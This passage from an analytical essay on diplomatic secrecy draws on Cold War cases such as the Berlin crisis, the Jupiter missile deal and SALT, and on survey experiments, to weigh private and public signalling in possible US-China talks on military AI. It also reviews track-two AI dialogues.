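Trager's later book, *Diplomacy* (2017), tests his ideas on British diplomatic documents from 1855 to 1914. *Roundtable XI-16* (Maddux, Hall and colleagues, 2020), a set of reviews of the book, describes an example from 1859, when Austria and the kingdom of Piedmont-Sardinia had forces facing each other. Other powers suggested that both pull back. Austria privately refused and insisted that Piedmont move first, and the British ambassador to Austria concluded that compromise was hopeless. Turning down a reasonable offer had convinced others that Austria was willing to fight. Austria went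 to war with Piedmont and France that spring.

The reviewers admired the book but doubted how much its evidence shows. Sartori, one of the reviewers, noted that diplomats' reports may not reveal what they thought, since they also wrote to impress their superiors. Todd Hall pointed out that European diplomats before 1914 were experienced and shared rules and expectations. A Russian official in 1876 knew what a great power meant when it said it could not guarantee its neutrality. American and Chinese officials have had little time to develop such a shared language for AI, so one side may intend a hint as a grave warning and the other may take it as a routine remark.

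### What the White House believed about Berlin

Katagiri and Min compared public and private messages using over 18,000 documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958–63, when the Soviet Union repeatedly threatened Western access to West Berlin. For private Soviet statements, they used 3,977 US State Department documents, mostly cables from American diplomats. For public statements, they used 10,715 documents from the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which translated Soviet broadcasts and press releases. Another 3,726 documents, from the White House, recorded how American leaders interpreted the Soviet messages.

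They divided the documents into segments of about 300 words and read 1,909 themselves. They looked in the Soviet messages for signs that Moscow was willing to use force over Berlin, such as threats to close the access routes, and in the White House documents for signs that American officials believed Moscow was willing. They then used these examples to train a statistical model, which scored the remaining segments from 0 to 1. For actions, they searched *New York Times* coverage and found 91 hostile military events. In 81 of these, Soviet or East German forces stopped or detained military convoys.

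They then tested whether White House concern rose in weeks with more threats or hostile actions. The table gives estimates from their April 2018 manuscript. These estimates include only statements by high-ranking Soviet officials and control for US elections, other US-Soviet disputes and the change of president. The last column shows the eventual change in the number of White House documents expressing concern, compared with the average of about 2.5 a week.

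| One additional event in a week | Estimate (standard error) | Change in White House documents |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile military action | 0.200 (0.078) | +11.6% |
| Private statement of resolve | 0.092 (0.034) | +5.4% |
| Public statement of resolve | 0.048 (0.065) | +2.8% |

Actions had the largest effect, about twice that of private statements. Katagiri and Min concluded that private statements were also more effective than public ones, but these estimates do not firmly establish that. A 95 per cent interval for the public estimate runs from about −0.08 to 0.18, and the private estimate of 0.092 falls well within it. Both kinds of statement also had small effects. One more private threat eventually led to about 0.13 additional White House documents.

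The weekly data also cannot prove that the Soviet statements caused the concern. A new dispute at the border could have prompted Soviet officials to make private threats and American officials to worry in the same week. The results were largely the same when Katagiri and Min used the previous week's signals, which makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

They attribute the advantage of private messages to the noise in public statements, meaning irrelevant or contradictory information that hides the message a government wants to send. Officials tailor public statements to the many audiences that hear them. President Richard Nixon aimed his "silent majority" speech of November 1969 at American voters, but the North Vietnamese heard it too and accused him of using it to undermine secret peace talks. Leaders also have little time to work out which public statements matter.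 Of the 172 meetings that the US National Security Council held between 1958 and Kennedy's death in November 1963, only 13 explicitly discussed Germany or Berlin.

The scores provide some support for this explanation. High-ranking Soviet officials were more consistent in private statements than in public ones, with score variances of 0.019 and 0.029 respectively. Private statements were also more consistent in the most dangerous months of 1961 (0.018 against 0.031), even though a leader who wanted to make a public commitment then had good reason to be clear.

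But outside those months, the private messages were harsher on average, scoring 0.46 compared with 0.31 for public statements. Part of this difference may come from how the Americans gathered the material. The broadcast service collected public Soviet statements in bulk, while diplomats chose which conversations to report and had good reason to report threats. Even so, the Berlin documents contain no sign that Soviet officials were milder in private than in public.

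When people expected direct talks between Trump and the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, Min warned that negotiations that begin at the top are less likely to stay private and more likely to turn into public posturing. He thought lower-level officials should work out the issues first. The same concern applies to AI talks that depend on meetings between Trump and Xi, because those meetings attract worldwide attention even when the leaders speak in private.

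### What survey respondents believed

An experiment on American citizens had a different result. In *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats*, Takei (2024) asked 1,203 of them to judge how likely a country was to stand firm in an imaginary crisis. He used a conjoint design, which randomly varies several features of each scenario to measure how much each one affects people's answers. Both public and private threats made respondents think the country was more likely to stand firm, and public threats had a slightly larger effect. The effect of a public threat also depended on domestic political conditions, which Takei took as evidence that audience costs were responsible.

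A later experiment tested whether people being threatened think about the other leader's audience. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, told 1,404 Americans about a country that wanted the United States to close a military base in a neighboring state. In some versions, its leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing. Respondents expected that leader to have much less support at home than one who had made no threat, a difference of 28.6 percentage points. Whether the country was a democracy or a dictatorship made little difference to this gap, or to how much the threat changed respondents' estimates of the chance of an attack. This suggests that Americans could take a public threat from Beijing as seriously as one from a democracy, contrary to Fearon's prediction.

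Takei's finding and the Berlin study can both be right, because they measure different things. Survey respondents read one clear threat without distractions, so the experiment shows how much publicity adds to a threat that people have noticed and understood. White House officials had to pick threats out of thousands of Soviet statements. Suppose a public threat raises a reader's estimate of the rival's resolve by 12 points and a private one by 10, but officials notice only half of the public threats and nine-tenths of the private ones. The average effect is then 6 points for a public threat and 9 for a private one.

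Officials may also judge threats differently from ordinary citizens. Scholten and Zhirkov (2025), in *Public and expert preferences in survey experiments in foreign policy*, note that most such experiments sample the general public, although experts arguably have more influence over foreign policy. The difference may be small, since Takei and colleagues cite an earlier study of resolve in which the results from ordinary Americans largely held for members of Israel's parliament. But politicians reading an imaginary scenario, like ordinary respondents, face none of the distractions of a real crisis and have no history with the leader making the threat.

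Both studies measured perceived resolve, not whether private messages reduced escalation or helped the parties reach an agreement. A government that believes a threat may respond by arming itself. In July 1961, after Khrushchev had renewed his Berlin ultimatum at the Vienna meeting, Kennedy went on television to warn Americans of the danger of nuclear war and discuss fallout shelters.

### From threats to assurances

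In AI talks, governments will often need to convince each other that they are showing restraint. One might promise to keep AI out of nuclear command, or say that an alarming cyberattack was an accident and that it has shut down the system responsible. Believing such an assurance is riskier than believing a threat, because a government that gives in to a bluff loses something it could have kept, while a false assurance may let its rival gain a military advantage that it discovers too late.

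Suppose a government is deciding whether to hold back a military AI system because its rival has promised to do the same. Compared with going ahead, the government gains 10 by holding back if the rival keeps the promise and loses 30 if the rival breaks it. It should rely on the promise only if it thinks the rival is more than 75 per cent likely to keep it. A belief of 60 per cent was enough to make a private threat work in the earlier example, but it would not be enough here.

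Kurizaki's argument helps only a little with this problem. Secrecy can spare a leader the embarrassment of accepting a rival's demand for restraint, but it gives neither side more reason to think the other will comply. Secrecy may make trusting the rival slightly easier, because a leader deceived in private looks less foolish at home. If public embarrassment raised the leader's loss from 30 to 40, the leader would need to be 80 per cent confident of compliance instead of 75.

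A reputation for honesty deters false promises only if the other side finds out about them. Rivals can expose a bluff by resisting, but a government could break a promise about a secret AI system for years without anyone noticing. In the earlier example, where a successful bluff gained 10, a government had reason to be honest if its reputation was worth more than 15. If its rival would discover only one broken promise in 20, the reputation would have to be worth more than 190. Private assurances about AI will therefore be more convincing where the other side has a way to check them.

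The risk to the wider relationship discourages false threats but not false assurances. A threat can damage relations, so governments that care little about an issue tend not to make one. An assurance improves relations if the rival believes it, and a government with hostile plans may want that even more than a peaceful one does. The Berlin study doesn't test whether private assurances are credible, because Katagiri and Min coded the Soviet messages for willingness to use force, not for offers of restraint.

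Some private assurances expose the sender to risk. A government that explains how its AI system failed gives the rival information about a weakness, which it would be less likely to do if it planned a confrontation. According to Maddux and colleagues, Trager's book makes a similar argument about states that seek better relations with one rival because they expect a conflict with another. These states reveal that they are in a difficult position, which the rival could exploit. A promise that would be unpopular at home is also risky, because the rival could leak it. If Trump privately assured Xi that he would not tighten chip controls for a year, Xi could embarrass him by revealing the promise. Xi would still have to decide whether Trump feared that embarrassment enough to keep his word.

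Even a threat depends partly on an assurance, because the receiver has to believe that complying will leave it better off. If Washington privately told Beijing to accept limits on military AI or face tighter chip controls, Beijing would want to know whether accepting the limits would keep the controls from tightening. It would have reason to doubt that, since the Commerce Department tightened the controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

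## What secret talks have gained and cost

In October 1962, Khrushchev relied on an American assurance that he could not make public, and the Americans kept their word. This case and two others, the US-Soviet arms talks of 1969–72 and the US-Iran talks of 2012–13, show what secrecy made possible and whom it hurt. Because all three ended in agreement, they cannot show how often secret talks succeed.

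### The missiles in Turkey

By the evening of 27 October, the Soviet missile bases in Cuba were close to operational and an American reconnaissance pilot was dead. Khrushchev had demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey in exchange for a Soviet withdrawal. President Kennedy sent a formal letter offering only a promise not to invade Cuba, and had his brother tell Ambassador Dobrynin privately that the United States would also remove the Jupiters.

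The National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents, has published Dobrynin's cable about the conversation alongside the American accounts. According to the cable, Robert Kennedy said that removing the missiles would take four to five months and that the president could say nothing about it in public, because a unilateral announcement would tear NATO apart. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, recalled a further condition, that any Soviet reference to the assurance would void it.

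The Americans disagreed about what they had promised. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, said he had suggested passing on the news as information about missiles that were leaving anyway. In his posthumous memoir, Robert Kennedy described refusing any quid pro quo. But Theodore Sorensen, who edited the memoir, admitted in 1989 that Kennedy's diary had been "very explicit" that the missiles were part of the deal, and that he had cut this out.

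Khrushchev accepted the secrecy. He told Kennedy in a private letter the next day that he understood "the delicacy involved for you", according to The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022). Kennedy rejected Khrushchev's proposal to put the trade in writing, according to Portside's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022).

It is less clear how much the promise mattered. *Assessing Credibility* (Framel, 2023), a study of signals in the crisis, found that private messages sometimes influenced both leaders but worked together with public ones. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who used Soviet archives, argued that Khrushchev had already decided to retreat before Dobrynin's report reached him. If so, the promise made his retreat easier but did not cause it.

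Keeping the promise secret afterwards meant misleading colleagues, Congress and an ally. Only nine American officials knew of it, and Vice President Johnson was not one of them, according to Burr and Nuti's *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Rusk knew, but he still signed a memorandum to the president in which State Department officials, unaware of the promise, argued against removing the missiles. He and Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, told Congress there had been no deal. Kennedy and McNamara told the Italian prime minister the same, since Italy was losing its Jupiters too.

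Turkey's defense minister complained that the withdrawal would leave his country in a state of "aloneness". To compensate, Washington offered submarine patrols in the Mediterranean and earlier delivery of fighter-bombers. Despite the secrecy, many people guessed that there had been a deal. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, reported from Rome in January 1963 that almost everyone he talked to suspected one, and some pointed to the 1 April deadline for starting the removals. That date roughly fits the four to five months that Robert Kennedy had mentioned to Dobrynin.

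### The back channel on strategic arms

In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in November 1969, the official American delegation under Gerard Smith met Soviet negotiators in Helsinki and Vienna. Kissinger, by then President Nixon's national security adviser, was also negotiating with Dobrynin in Washington, and Smith did not know how far those talks went.

The official talks had stalled over what to limit. Moscow wanted to limit missile defenses first, while Washington wanted to limit offensive missiles as well, because the Soviet Union was building them quickly. Kissinger and Dobrynin worked out a compromise in which the two governments would concentrate on a treaty about defenses and agree on some offensive limits alongside it. The governments announced the compromise on 20 May 1971. Smith and the secretary of state, William Rogers, had learned of it the day before.

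The compromise did not settle whether the offensive limits would cover missiles on submarines. Kissinger had indicated to Dobrynin that the United States could accept either answer. The Pentagon wanted them included because the Soviet Union was building submarines so quickly, so Smith's delegation had to ask for a limit that the White House had already treated as optional. Kissinger obtained it on a secret trip to Moscow in April 1972, but the ceilings were high. The Soviet Union could have up to 950 launchers on 62 modern submarines, and the United States up to 710 on 44. Smith's delegation was still in Helsinki in May when Nixon and Kissinger settled the last terms at the Moscow summit.

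Nixon valued the arrangement. Framel recounts that on 29 May, three days after the signing, he told the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to "rely on what I say in private channel" and not on what anyone else said. A rival benefits from knowing whose statements are authoritative, but Nixon was also telling Brezhnev to discount the officials who would have to carry out the agreements.

The Senate approved the missile defense treaty by 88 votes to 2, and it lasted for 30 years. The offensive limits met more resistance. Senator Henry Jackson persuaded Congress to demand that any future treaty set limits for the United States no lower than the Soviet Union's, and in 1974 he accused Kissinger of hiding side understandings about submarine missiles, which Kissinger denied. Secrecy does not explain all of this resistance. The ceilings were unequal partly because the Soviet Union had more missiles under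 construction, and Jackson would probably have objected to them however the two sides had reached them.

### The talks in Oman

The United States and Iran had no diplomatic relations, and Iran's public talks with six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) about its nuclear program were making no progress. American officials met Iranians secretly in Muscat in July 2012, with Oman as the go-between. William Burns, the deputy secretary of state, led a larger team there in early 2013, and the talks sped up after Hassan Rouhani won Iran's presidential election that June.

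Secrecy let the Americans explore allowing Iran to keep a small, closely inspected uranium enrichment program, an idea that Israel and many members of Congress would have attacked at once. It also let Iranian officials find out whether the offer was serious before anyone could accuse them of weakness for talking to Washington.

At the end of September 2013, President Obama told the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, about the secret channel with Iran. The other five powers learned the details late. When ministers met in Geneva in early November, much of the text already existed, and the French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, publicly objected that it did too little about a reactor at Arak and Iran's stock of enriched uranium. The meeting ended without a deal. On 24 November the six powers and Iran agreed on a version with firmer language about the reactor, and news organizations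 revealed the channel the same day. The French objection embarrassed the Obama administration, but it may have improved the agreement.

| | Jupiter missiles, 1962 | Strategic arms, 1969–72 | Oman, 2012–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knew | Nine US officials and a few Soviet leaders | Nixon, Kissinger, a few aides and Soviet leaders | Small US and Iranian teams, their leaders and Oman |
| What secrecy made possible | A concession Kennedy would not make in public | A way around a deadlock over what to limit | Direct talks, and discussion of limited enrichment |
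| When it ended | 1989 for US officials, though Khrushchev's memoirs described the trade in 1974 | In stages, from the 1971 announcement to the dispute of 1974 | Autumn 2013 |
| What it damaged | Candor with Congress and allies; Turkish confidence | The delegation's bargaining position; trust in Congress | Trust among the six powers, and with Israel and Gulf states |

The two governments kept their talks in Oman secret but did not need to hide the main bargain they reached. Kennedy kept part of his bargain secret, so his officials had to keep denying it for decades.

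### How secrecy does its damage

Negotiators who leave out their experts may not notice which words matter. The 1972 agreement allowed each side to enlarge its missile silos by no more than "10–15 percent" of their present dimensions, without making clear whether that meant the width, the depth or both. A silo 15 per cent wider has 32 per cent more volume, and one that is also 15 per cent deeper has 52 per cent more, which leaves room for a much bigger missile. The next arms treaty, signed in 1979, limited the increase in volume to 32 per cent. Kissinger's channel was not the only cause of the gap, since the official delegations also worked on the 1972 text, but having two sets of negotiators finish one document in two cities made such a gap more likely.

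A government can avoid some of these errors by bringing in a few specialists. The American team in the Iran channel included James Timbie, a State Department physicist with decades of experience in arms control. Specialists also need enough time to test the wording, which leaders at a summit rarely allow.

Allies and legislators who were kept out of secret talks may resist the result, even if they could have accepted its terms. In 2012 the European Parliament rejected the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement after years of negotiation. *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors* (Juhl and Hilpert, 2019) lists the secrecy of the talks and fears for freedom of expression among the main reasons. European Union law requires negotiators to keep the Parliament "immediately and fully informed" about such agreements, though some members complain that they still see only selected documents.

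The scholar Mikhail Troitskiy recommends briefing key legislators and allies in confidence so that the terms do not surprise them, according to the Fletcher Russia and Eurasia Program's *Secrecy and Mediation in the Russo‑Ukrainian War*. But briefing more people makes a leak more likely. If each person who knows a secret has an independent 2 per cent chance of revealing it, a group of nine has an 83 per cent chance of keeping it, while a group of 50 has only a 36 per cent chance. Negotiators therefore do better to brief legislators and allies late in the talks, when a leak can do less harm, but early enough for them to change the text.

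Officials can also use leaks to discredit colleagues. Adlai Stevenson, the US ambassador to the United Nations, had argued during the Cuban crisis for trading away the Jupiter missiles. In December 1962, a magazine article with inside information portrayed him as an appeaser. Portside describes letters that implicate Kennedy in the attack, although Kennedy had secretly made the trade. Stevenson did not know about the trade, so he could not cite it in his defense.

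Kennedy made his promise to remove the Jupiter missiles conditional on secrecy, which gave Moscow a reason to keep quiet, but only until the missiles were gone. The condition also did nothing to deter people who wanted the deal to fail. The best protection against them is to keep the secret period short and agree in advance on what both governments will say if the story gets out. Agreeing on a statement will be harder for a government that has already denied the talks.

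Secret promises can also fail when the leader who made them leaves office. In letters in late 1972 and early 1973, Nixon privately promised South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, that the United States would respond with force if North Vietnam broke the coming peace agreement. Congress did not see the letters, and in 1973 it banned American combat in Indochina. When North Vietnam overran the South in 1975, Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, did not carry out the promise. Kennedy's promise to remove the Jupiter missiles avoided this problem because the missiles were gone by the end of April 1963, before his death.

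A government can protect a longer-term promise by writing it down and sharing the text with people who will still be in office later. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the executive branch to send Congress the text of international agreements, and allows it to send sensitive ones to committees in confidence. A president can try to avoid this requirement by saying that an assurance is not an agreement, as Rusk said of the message about the Jupiter missiles. Publishing a promise doesn't guarantee that it will last. President Trump took the United States out of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, although its main terms were public and Congress had reviewed it.

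### How the public reacts

Voters dislike secrecy, but they may dislike failure much more. Myrick's *Why So Secretive?* reports three survey experiments from November 2018, each with about 1,000 American adults. The experiments were about secret interventions abroad, not secret negotiations. Respondents read, for example, about the United States helping rebels against a dictator and about a civil war that threatened to spread. In one scenario the government told the public about the operation, and in the other it kept the operation secret. Respondents rated their approval from 1 to 7 before and after learning whether the operation had succeeded.

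| Change in approval on the 7-point scale | Secrecy, before the outcome | Secrecy, after the outcome | Success instead of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: money and weapons, or troops | −0.60 | −0.16 | +1.20 |
| Experiment 2: troops, sometimes against public opinion | −0.57 | −0.29 | +1.21 |
| Experiment 3: secrecy brings no military advantage | −0.89 | −0.55 | +1.19 |

Across her statistical models, success had 2.5 to 6.5 times as much effect as secrecy. People objected most to secrecy when military experts had said it would make no difference, which suggests that a government should be able to explain why it needed to negotiate in private. But while an intervention that topples a dictator has a visible result within a year or so, an AI agreement may succeed by preventing something that nobody would otherwise have noticed. Voters would then have to judge the agreement before they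 knew whether it had worked.

In July 2017, Juhl and Hilpert asked 2,575 people in Germany about an imaginary agreement between the European Union and Australia on either trade or the environment. One group read that all proposals had been published online immediately. A second read that the talks had been secret and that only the results were published online, after the talks ended. A third was told nothing about the process. All three groups were told of the same likely benefits and drawbacks.

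Secrecy made respondents about 16 percentage points less likely to rate an agreement favorably (95 per cent interval 12 to 20). An estimated 76 per cent approved of the environmental agreement when given no information about the process, compared with 57 per cent after secret talks. For the trade agreement, the shares were 44 and 36 per cent. Openness raised approval of the trade agreement to 56 per cent but made no detectable difference to approval of the environmental one.

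Publishing the result of secret talks does not by itself remove the public's objection, since the secret talks in this experiment ended with publication. But a popular agreement can survive the loss of support that secrecy causes, as the environmental one did. Germans had also just had a bitter public argument about secret trade talks with the United States, which may have made them more suspicious of secrecy than people would be in security negotiations.

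### The democratic objection

Whether secrecy is legitimate does not depend only on public opinion. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham called secrecy an instrument of conspiracy that should never be the system of a regular government. Citizens who do not know what their leaders are offering cannot object until it is too late, and leaders who get used to secrecy in foreign affairs may use it to escape scrutiny in general.

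Woodrow Wilson made openness a principle of American diplomacy in 1918 when he called for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at". He soon explained that he meant to rule out secret agreements, not private discussions of delicate matters. Defenders of secret talks still usually draw this distinction, arguing that governments may bargain in private for a limited time if they then publish the whole result and let elected representatives reject it.

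The reply meets only part of the objection. A legislature that receives a finished text can only accept or reject it, and rejecting it may damage relations with the rival more than never having negotiated would have. Legislators also cannot tell what else their negotiators could have obtained. An early confidential briefing gives a few of them some influence, but voters still have none until the text is public.

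Some moral philosophers would judge secret diplomacy by its results, while others would forbid deception whatever it achieved. Bjola (2014), in *Secret Diplomacy and the “Dirty Hand” Problem*, finds judging by results too permissive, because it sets no limit on secrecy when a breakthrough seems within reach, and a ban on deception too rigid. He suggests that before starting secret talks, a government consider the likelihood and seriousness of the conflict they might prevent, which lines it will not cross, whether another channel could work, and whether the way it holds the talks could make matters worse.

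By this test, Kennedy had a strong case for talking in secret on 27 October, because war was possible within days and there was no time for a NATO debate. Nixon's case for bypassing his own delegation was weaker, since he could have sent Smith new instructions. Bjola's test is about whether to begin secret talks, but the Jupiter deal also raises the question of when to end the secrecy. The danger of war had passed long before 1989, by which time American voters had spent a generation judging their leaders against a false account of how Kennedy had ended the crisis.

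### From private bargaining to a public agreement

The Oman talks and SALT both moved from private bargaining to a published text. Troitskiy recommends this order for mediators because private talks let leaders test concessions without grandstanding, and public commitments at chosen moments then make it harder to back out. He suggests starting with a modest public commitment, such as a guiding principle or a reciprocal step.

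Negotiating in private before seeking public approval makes an agreement more likely if secrecy raises the chance of producing a text by a larger factor than it lowers the chance of approval. If private talks have a 50 per cent chance of producing a text and the legislature then has a 60 per cent chance of approving it, the overall chance of an agreement is 30 per cent. If public talks have a 20 per cent chance of producing a text and a 90 per cent chance of approval, the overall chance is 18 per cent. With these numbers, private talks remain the better choice unless secrecy cuts the chance of approval below 36 per cent.

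Secret talks might produce an agreement that fails if negotiators lose touch with what their publics will accept. Bjola notes that many observers explain the failure of the 1993 Oslo agreement between Israel and the Palestinians this way. The negotiators had reached an understanding in secret, but their communities had not, and neither leadership could deliver everything the process required.

Going public too slowly causes a different problem. According to Troitskiy, a party can easily make an offer and then withdraw it when its positions are secret, and the public tends to blame the mediator for the lack of progress. In 2025, Washington's attempt to mediate between Russia and Ukraine was public knowledge, but few people knew the terms. A Russian idea for exchanging territory reportedly interested Kyiv and its European partners before Moscow withdrew it. Optimistic announcements make the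 problem worse because they raise expectations without committing anyone to a position.

The order also fails when the bargain depends on a term that one side can never publish. The Jupiter deal worked without publication because Kennedy could explain the withdrawal to Turkey, Italy and NATO as the replacement of obsolete missiles with submarines, and Khrushchev could check that the missiles were gone.

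### A limit on autonomous cyber operations

An AI agreement might bar the United States and China from letting an AI system attack power grids, hospitals or nuclear command networks in the other country unless a person has approved the target. Both governments would have good reasons to start talks in private, because each would be admitting that it has or expects to have such systems, and critics in each country would call the limit a gift to the rival.

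The wording would be as hard to get right as that of the silo clause. One approval might cover a single computer or a list of 10,000. An AI system that maps a power grid's weaknesses is not yet attacking it, but the grid's owner may see no difference. A defensive system might follow an intruder into a hospital server that the intruder had taken over. The private team would therefore need people who run cyber operations as well as diplomats and lawyers. They could reveal less by discussing forbidden effects, such as cutting off electricity, rather than the tools that cause them.

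Allies would want to know whether the limit protected them. If it covered only American and Chinese networks, Japan and South Korea might conclude that their own networks had become permitted targets, and feel much as the Turkish defense minister did in 1962. Washington could brief its allies and the relevant congressional committees at the same time, once the main terms were settled but still open to change.

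The two governments could begin the public phase with a principle, such as that a person must answer for every attack on essential services, and publish the full rule once they had agreed on definitions. They could keep a list of particular networks confidential, because attackers could learn from it what each side values most. A secret exception for wartime would be much harder to defend, because legislators would be approving a limit that did not apply when it mattered most, and opponents could use a leak to discredit the whole agreement.

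If Congress seemed likely to reject the text, the two leaders might be tempted to exchange private promises, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did, but these would be harder to verify and keep. Soviet observers could confirm that the Jupiter missiles had left Turkey, and their removal fulfilled the promise. Beijing could not see whether an American operator had approved a target, and both governments would have to keep a promise of restraint indefinitely. Each new president would have to honor a promise that he or she might never have heard of.

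## Unofficial dialogue between experts

Governments that are not ready to negotiate, even in secret, can let private experts talk first. The experts cannot commit anyone to anything, so they can discuss subjects that officials would keep off an agenda. American and Chinese experts have talked about military AI since 2019, and some of them believe their talks helped lead to the two presidents' 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. That is hard to prove, partly because what makes unofficial talks easy to hold also makes their effects hard to trace.

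### How track two works

A convener first looks for participants who understand the subject and whom officials will listen to. Few people meet both requirements, so conveners usually settle for former officials. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes a series of talks whose American participants included Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. Another participant said that people like them could debrief their old colleagues "over a beer".

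In China, experts with access to officials are less free to speak. According to Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, few Chinese technology leaders and AI experts now dare to contradict national policy. An American who hears the official line from a Chinese expert therefore learns little. If the expert departs from it, the American can't tell whether Beijing is testing an idea or the expert is speaking personally. Participants may also not know which officials to brief. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that no single US institution is clearly responsible for evaluating AI models or for diplomacy about their risks, and that China has a similar problem.

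The participants then agree on ground rules. Under the widely used Chatham House Rule, they may repeat what they hear but may not reveal who said it or whom that person represents. The dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy was stricter, and published nothing for its first few years. Chris Meserole, who helped to start it, said in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) that this took pressure off the conversations. He also credited the dinners, because participants who had got to know each other there found it easier to continue by video during the pandemic.

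Experts define their terms early, since two sides can argue for months about a word they use differently. Shanahan said that the Americans and Chinese talked past each other about lethal autonomous weapons until both put their definitions in writing. The Pentagon's definition covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A paper that China submitted to United Nations talks in 2018 listed five features of such weapons, including the inability of anyone to stop them once started and the ability to learn to do more than people expect. China could support a ban on weapons with all five features and still build most of what the Pentagon would call autonomous.

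The Brookings-Tsinghua teams compared the definitions that their governments' agencies had published, instead of trying to negotiate a common definition for each term. Xiao Qian, who has taken part since the start, said the teams drew encouragement from the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five main nuclear powers published in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussion.

Before the early rounds, the teams also exchanged memos on how they understood AI, and Meserole thought the most useful were about how AI systems fail. If each side believes that the other doesn't understand these failures and will deploy unsafe systems, both have a reason to rush. The memos gave participants evidence to use against colleagues at home who made that argument.

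Scenario exercises help participants get away from prepared positions. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed games for the Brookings dialogue, wrote scenarios about accidents that could have happened to either country, without saying which was to blame. When the teams met in person, she could put Americans and Chinese on the same side. The two teams also took turns proposing scenarios, and each learned what the other feared by seeing which ones it chose.

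In one exercise in Shanahan's series, a weapon from an imaginary country killed another country's pilot because the weapon's algorithm had gone wrong. The players realized that in a tense relationship nobody would believe it was an accident, so they started drafting standards for an investigation. The standards were meant to let the injured country trust that its rival would find the cause and keep the weapon out of service until it had fixed the fault. They were much more specific than a promise to use AI responsibly. Other conversations went less well. During a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese participant proposed a safety level of 75 per cent and asked whether that would mean "one dead American". The American who recalled this was not sure whether it was a joke.

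Finally, participants report to their governments. Shanahan's team met Pentagon officials before its May 2024 meeting in Thailand and planned to meet them again afterwards. Some dialogues also try to include officials. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which runs talks with Chinese experts on safeguards against accidental or unauthorized nuclear use, listed an upgrade to track 1.5 among its possible next steps and mentioned an invitation for American experts to attend a forum hosted by China's defense ministry (NTI 2026).

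The governments can use what they hear or ignore it. R. David Edelman, a former US official in the Brookings dialogue, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability". Officials rarely have time for long exploratory discussions, and deniability lets them benefit from the experts' discussions without answering for them. It also means a government that adopts an expert's idea has little reason to say where it came from.

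### Pugwash and missile defense

The same problem affects the Pugwash conferences, the best-known example from the Cold War. The first took place in July 1957, when 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. The conferences became regular, and many of the scientists who attended advised their governments.

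They discussed whether defenses against missiles made nuclear war more likely. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and one of them builds a defense that can stop 300. If its rival attacks first, 700 missiles get through. But if the defended country attacks first and destroys 700 of its rival's missiles, it can stop all 300 that remain. The defense protects the country best when it attacks first, so the rival has a reason to build more missiles, or to fire early in a crisis.

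Jack Ruina, a former director of the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, and fellow American scientist Murray Gell-Mann argued against missile defense at the 1964 Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. Soviet participants were mostly unpersuaded because they saw nothing threatening about defending a city, but scientists from the two countries kept discussing the issue at later conferences and in a smaller bilateral group. By the time the SALT negotiations were under way, Moscow wanted to limit defenses first, and in 1972 it signed the treaty limiting them. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista later argued that the scientists' contacts had helped change Soviet policy.

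Other causes could have produced the same change. Officials also made the argument against missile defense, as Robert McNamara did in June 1967 to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who reacted angrily and defended missile defense as moral. Soviet engineers were also struggling with the system they were building around Moscow, and in August 1969 the US Senate narrowly voted to let Nixon build an American one, so the Soviet Union faced an expensive race against a richer rival. Soviet scientists could also work out the argument themselves. Andrei Sakharov, who worked on secret weapons and did not attend the conferences, wrote to the Soviet leadership in July 1967 in favor of limiting missile defenses.

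To show that Pugwash mattered, a historian would need evidence that Soviet participants took the argument home, that it reached people with a say in the decision, and that those people relied on it. The first two steps are plausible, because senior members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences attended. The third is harder to establish, because Kosygin was still rejecting the argument three years after Udaipur. If the scientists' talks did have an effect, it was slow, and the other causes had time to contribute. Under any of these explanations, the scientists may also have helped by making sure that someone in Moscow understood what McNamara meant.

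### The AI dialogues

Experts from China and Western countries now discuss AI in many forums. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who works on AI safety, wrote in September 2026 that Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organization, counted 12 track-two dialogues. In spring 2024 there were eight, even with track 1.5 included, and only two focused on the safety of the most advanced models. Any such count omits secret talks and depends on whether it includes dialogues on nuclear weapons or the digital economy that also discuss AI.

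The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue is the longest-running of those described here. According to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, it had held 14 rounds by June 2026 and each side had published three reports on terminology. The teams usually meet in neutral countries and have discussed subjects ranging from AI-generated disinformation to the use of nuclear weapons. The talks have also shown that the Chinese experts are more skeptical than the Americans that AI will soon match human abilities in every area. This suggests that they would see a limit meant to prevent it as less urgent.

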